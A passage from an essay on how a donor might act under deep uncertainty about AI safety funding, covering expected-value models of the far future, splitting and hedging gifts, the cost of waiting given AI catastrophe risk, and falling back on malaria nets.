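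Space settlement changes the result, because the number of settled stars grows with the cube of time. If people spread at a tenth of the speed of light and each star supports 300 million of them, an event about every 7,000 years would be rare enough. Tarsney concludes that the case for the far future looks strong for someone who simply maximises expected value, but that on some plausible views it depends on tiny chances of enormous benefits.

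The choice of *p* matters a great deal. In the least favourable of the nine scenarios that Rethink Priorities thought plausible, $1 million cuts the risk of extinction by about a million times as much as Tarsney assumes. If a cut that large lasted the thousand years, the grant would be the better choice even if people were confined to Earth and a disaster struck every 50 years. The model is therefore a good answer to the worry that nothing we do will last, but it doesn't much help a donor who can't tell whether *p* is positive. If she counts only people alive now, she doesn't need to predict the year 3000, but she still has to judge what the project will do in the next few years.

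### What can the donor do with her money?

Splitting a gift between projects, as many people do when in doubt, rarely increases the expected good a small donor does. Half of $1,000 usually does half as much good in each place, so she would do better to give it all to the project she expects to do more good. Splitting makes more sense if she dislikes the risk of achieving nothing. But a gift split between a helpful project and a harmful one may still achieve nothing, and splitting would not have helped Jill, because half a dose of each drug could still kill the patient.

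But a second gift can help if it guards against the way the first might go wrong. Mogensen discusses an example from Adam Elga in which someone is offered two bets on a statement. One pays $15 if the statement is false and loses $10 if it is true, and the other does the reverse. A person with no idea whether the statement is true could refuse either bet on its own, but taking both earns $5 for certain. A donor who fears that safety research will speed up AI could similarly fund both the research and a campaign to slow development. This works only if the campaign would offset enough of the harm, which may be as hard to judge as the effect of the research.

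She could instead look for work that is useful on many views. A group that independently checks companies' safety claims might appeal both to people who fear extinction and to people who worry about fraud or bias. Neel Nanda, a safety researcher who replied to Trazzi, similarly suggested that evaluators could state a set of assumptions and estimate what another million dollars would do if those assumptions were true. Donors could then see which projects do well under several sets. But a project everyone finds acceptable may be much less effective than the best project on any one view. Like drug A, it is a good choice if the alternatives might do serious harm, but a poor one if the worst they might do is fail.

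A donor who waits assumes that her money will still be useful later and that she will learn something in the meantime. Suppose she invests $1,000 at 5% a year, and each year there is some chance that an AI catastrophe or takeover makes the money useless. The table shows how much useful money she can expect to have.

| Yearly chance that the money comes too late | After one year | After ten years |
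|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,040 | $1,473 |
| 10% | $945 | $568 |

At 1%, she gains by waiting even if she learns nothing. At 10%, Christiano's rough figure for the coming year, a one-year wait is worthwhile if it helps her find a project about 6% more effective, which seems a modest requirement. A ten-year wait would have to make her money 76% more effective. She also loses by waiting if other donors fund the best projects first. Short timelines are therefore a strong argument against saving for the distant future, but not against taking a few months to find out which project to support. If her doubt is about effects centuries from now, a few more years won't resolve it.

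Finally, the donor could choose a cause with measured results, such as malaria nets. This assumes that an act's measured effects are a good guide to its total effects, or that she may set the unmeasured ones aside. Bracketing would justify setting them aside, and so would Greaves's reply to Lenman if the remaining uncertainty were symmetrical. Buying nets also involves complex cluelessness, but we know much more about what nets do for the people who sleep under them than about what the institute would do for anyone. If the donor still can't tell whether the institute would help or harm after an hour's reading and advice from someone trustworthy, she does nothing wrong by buying the nets.
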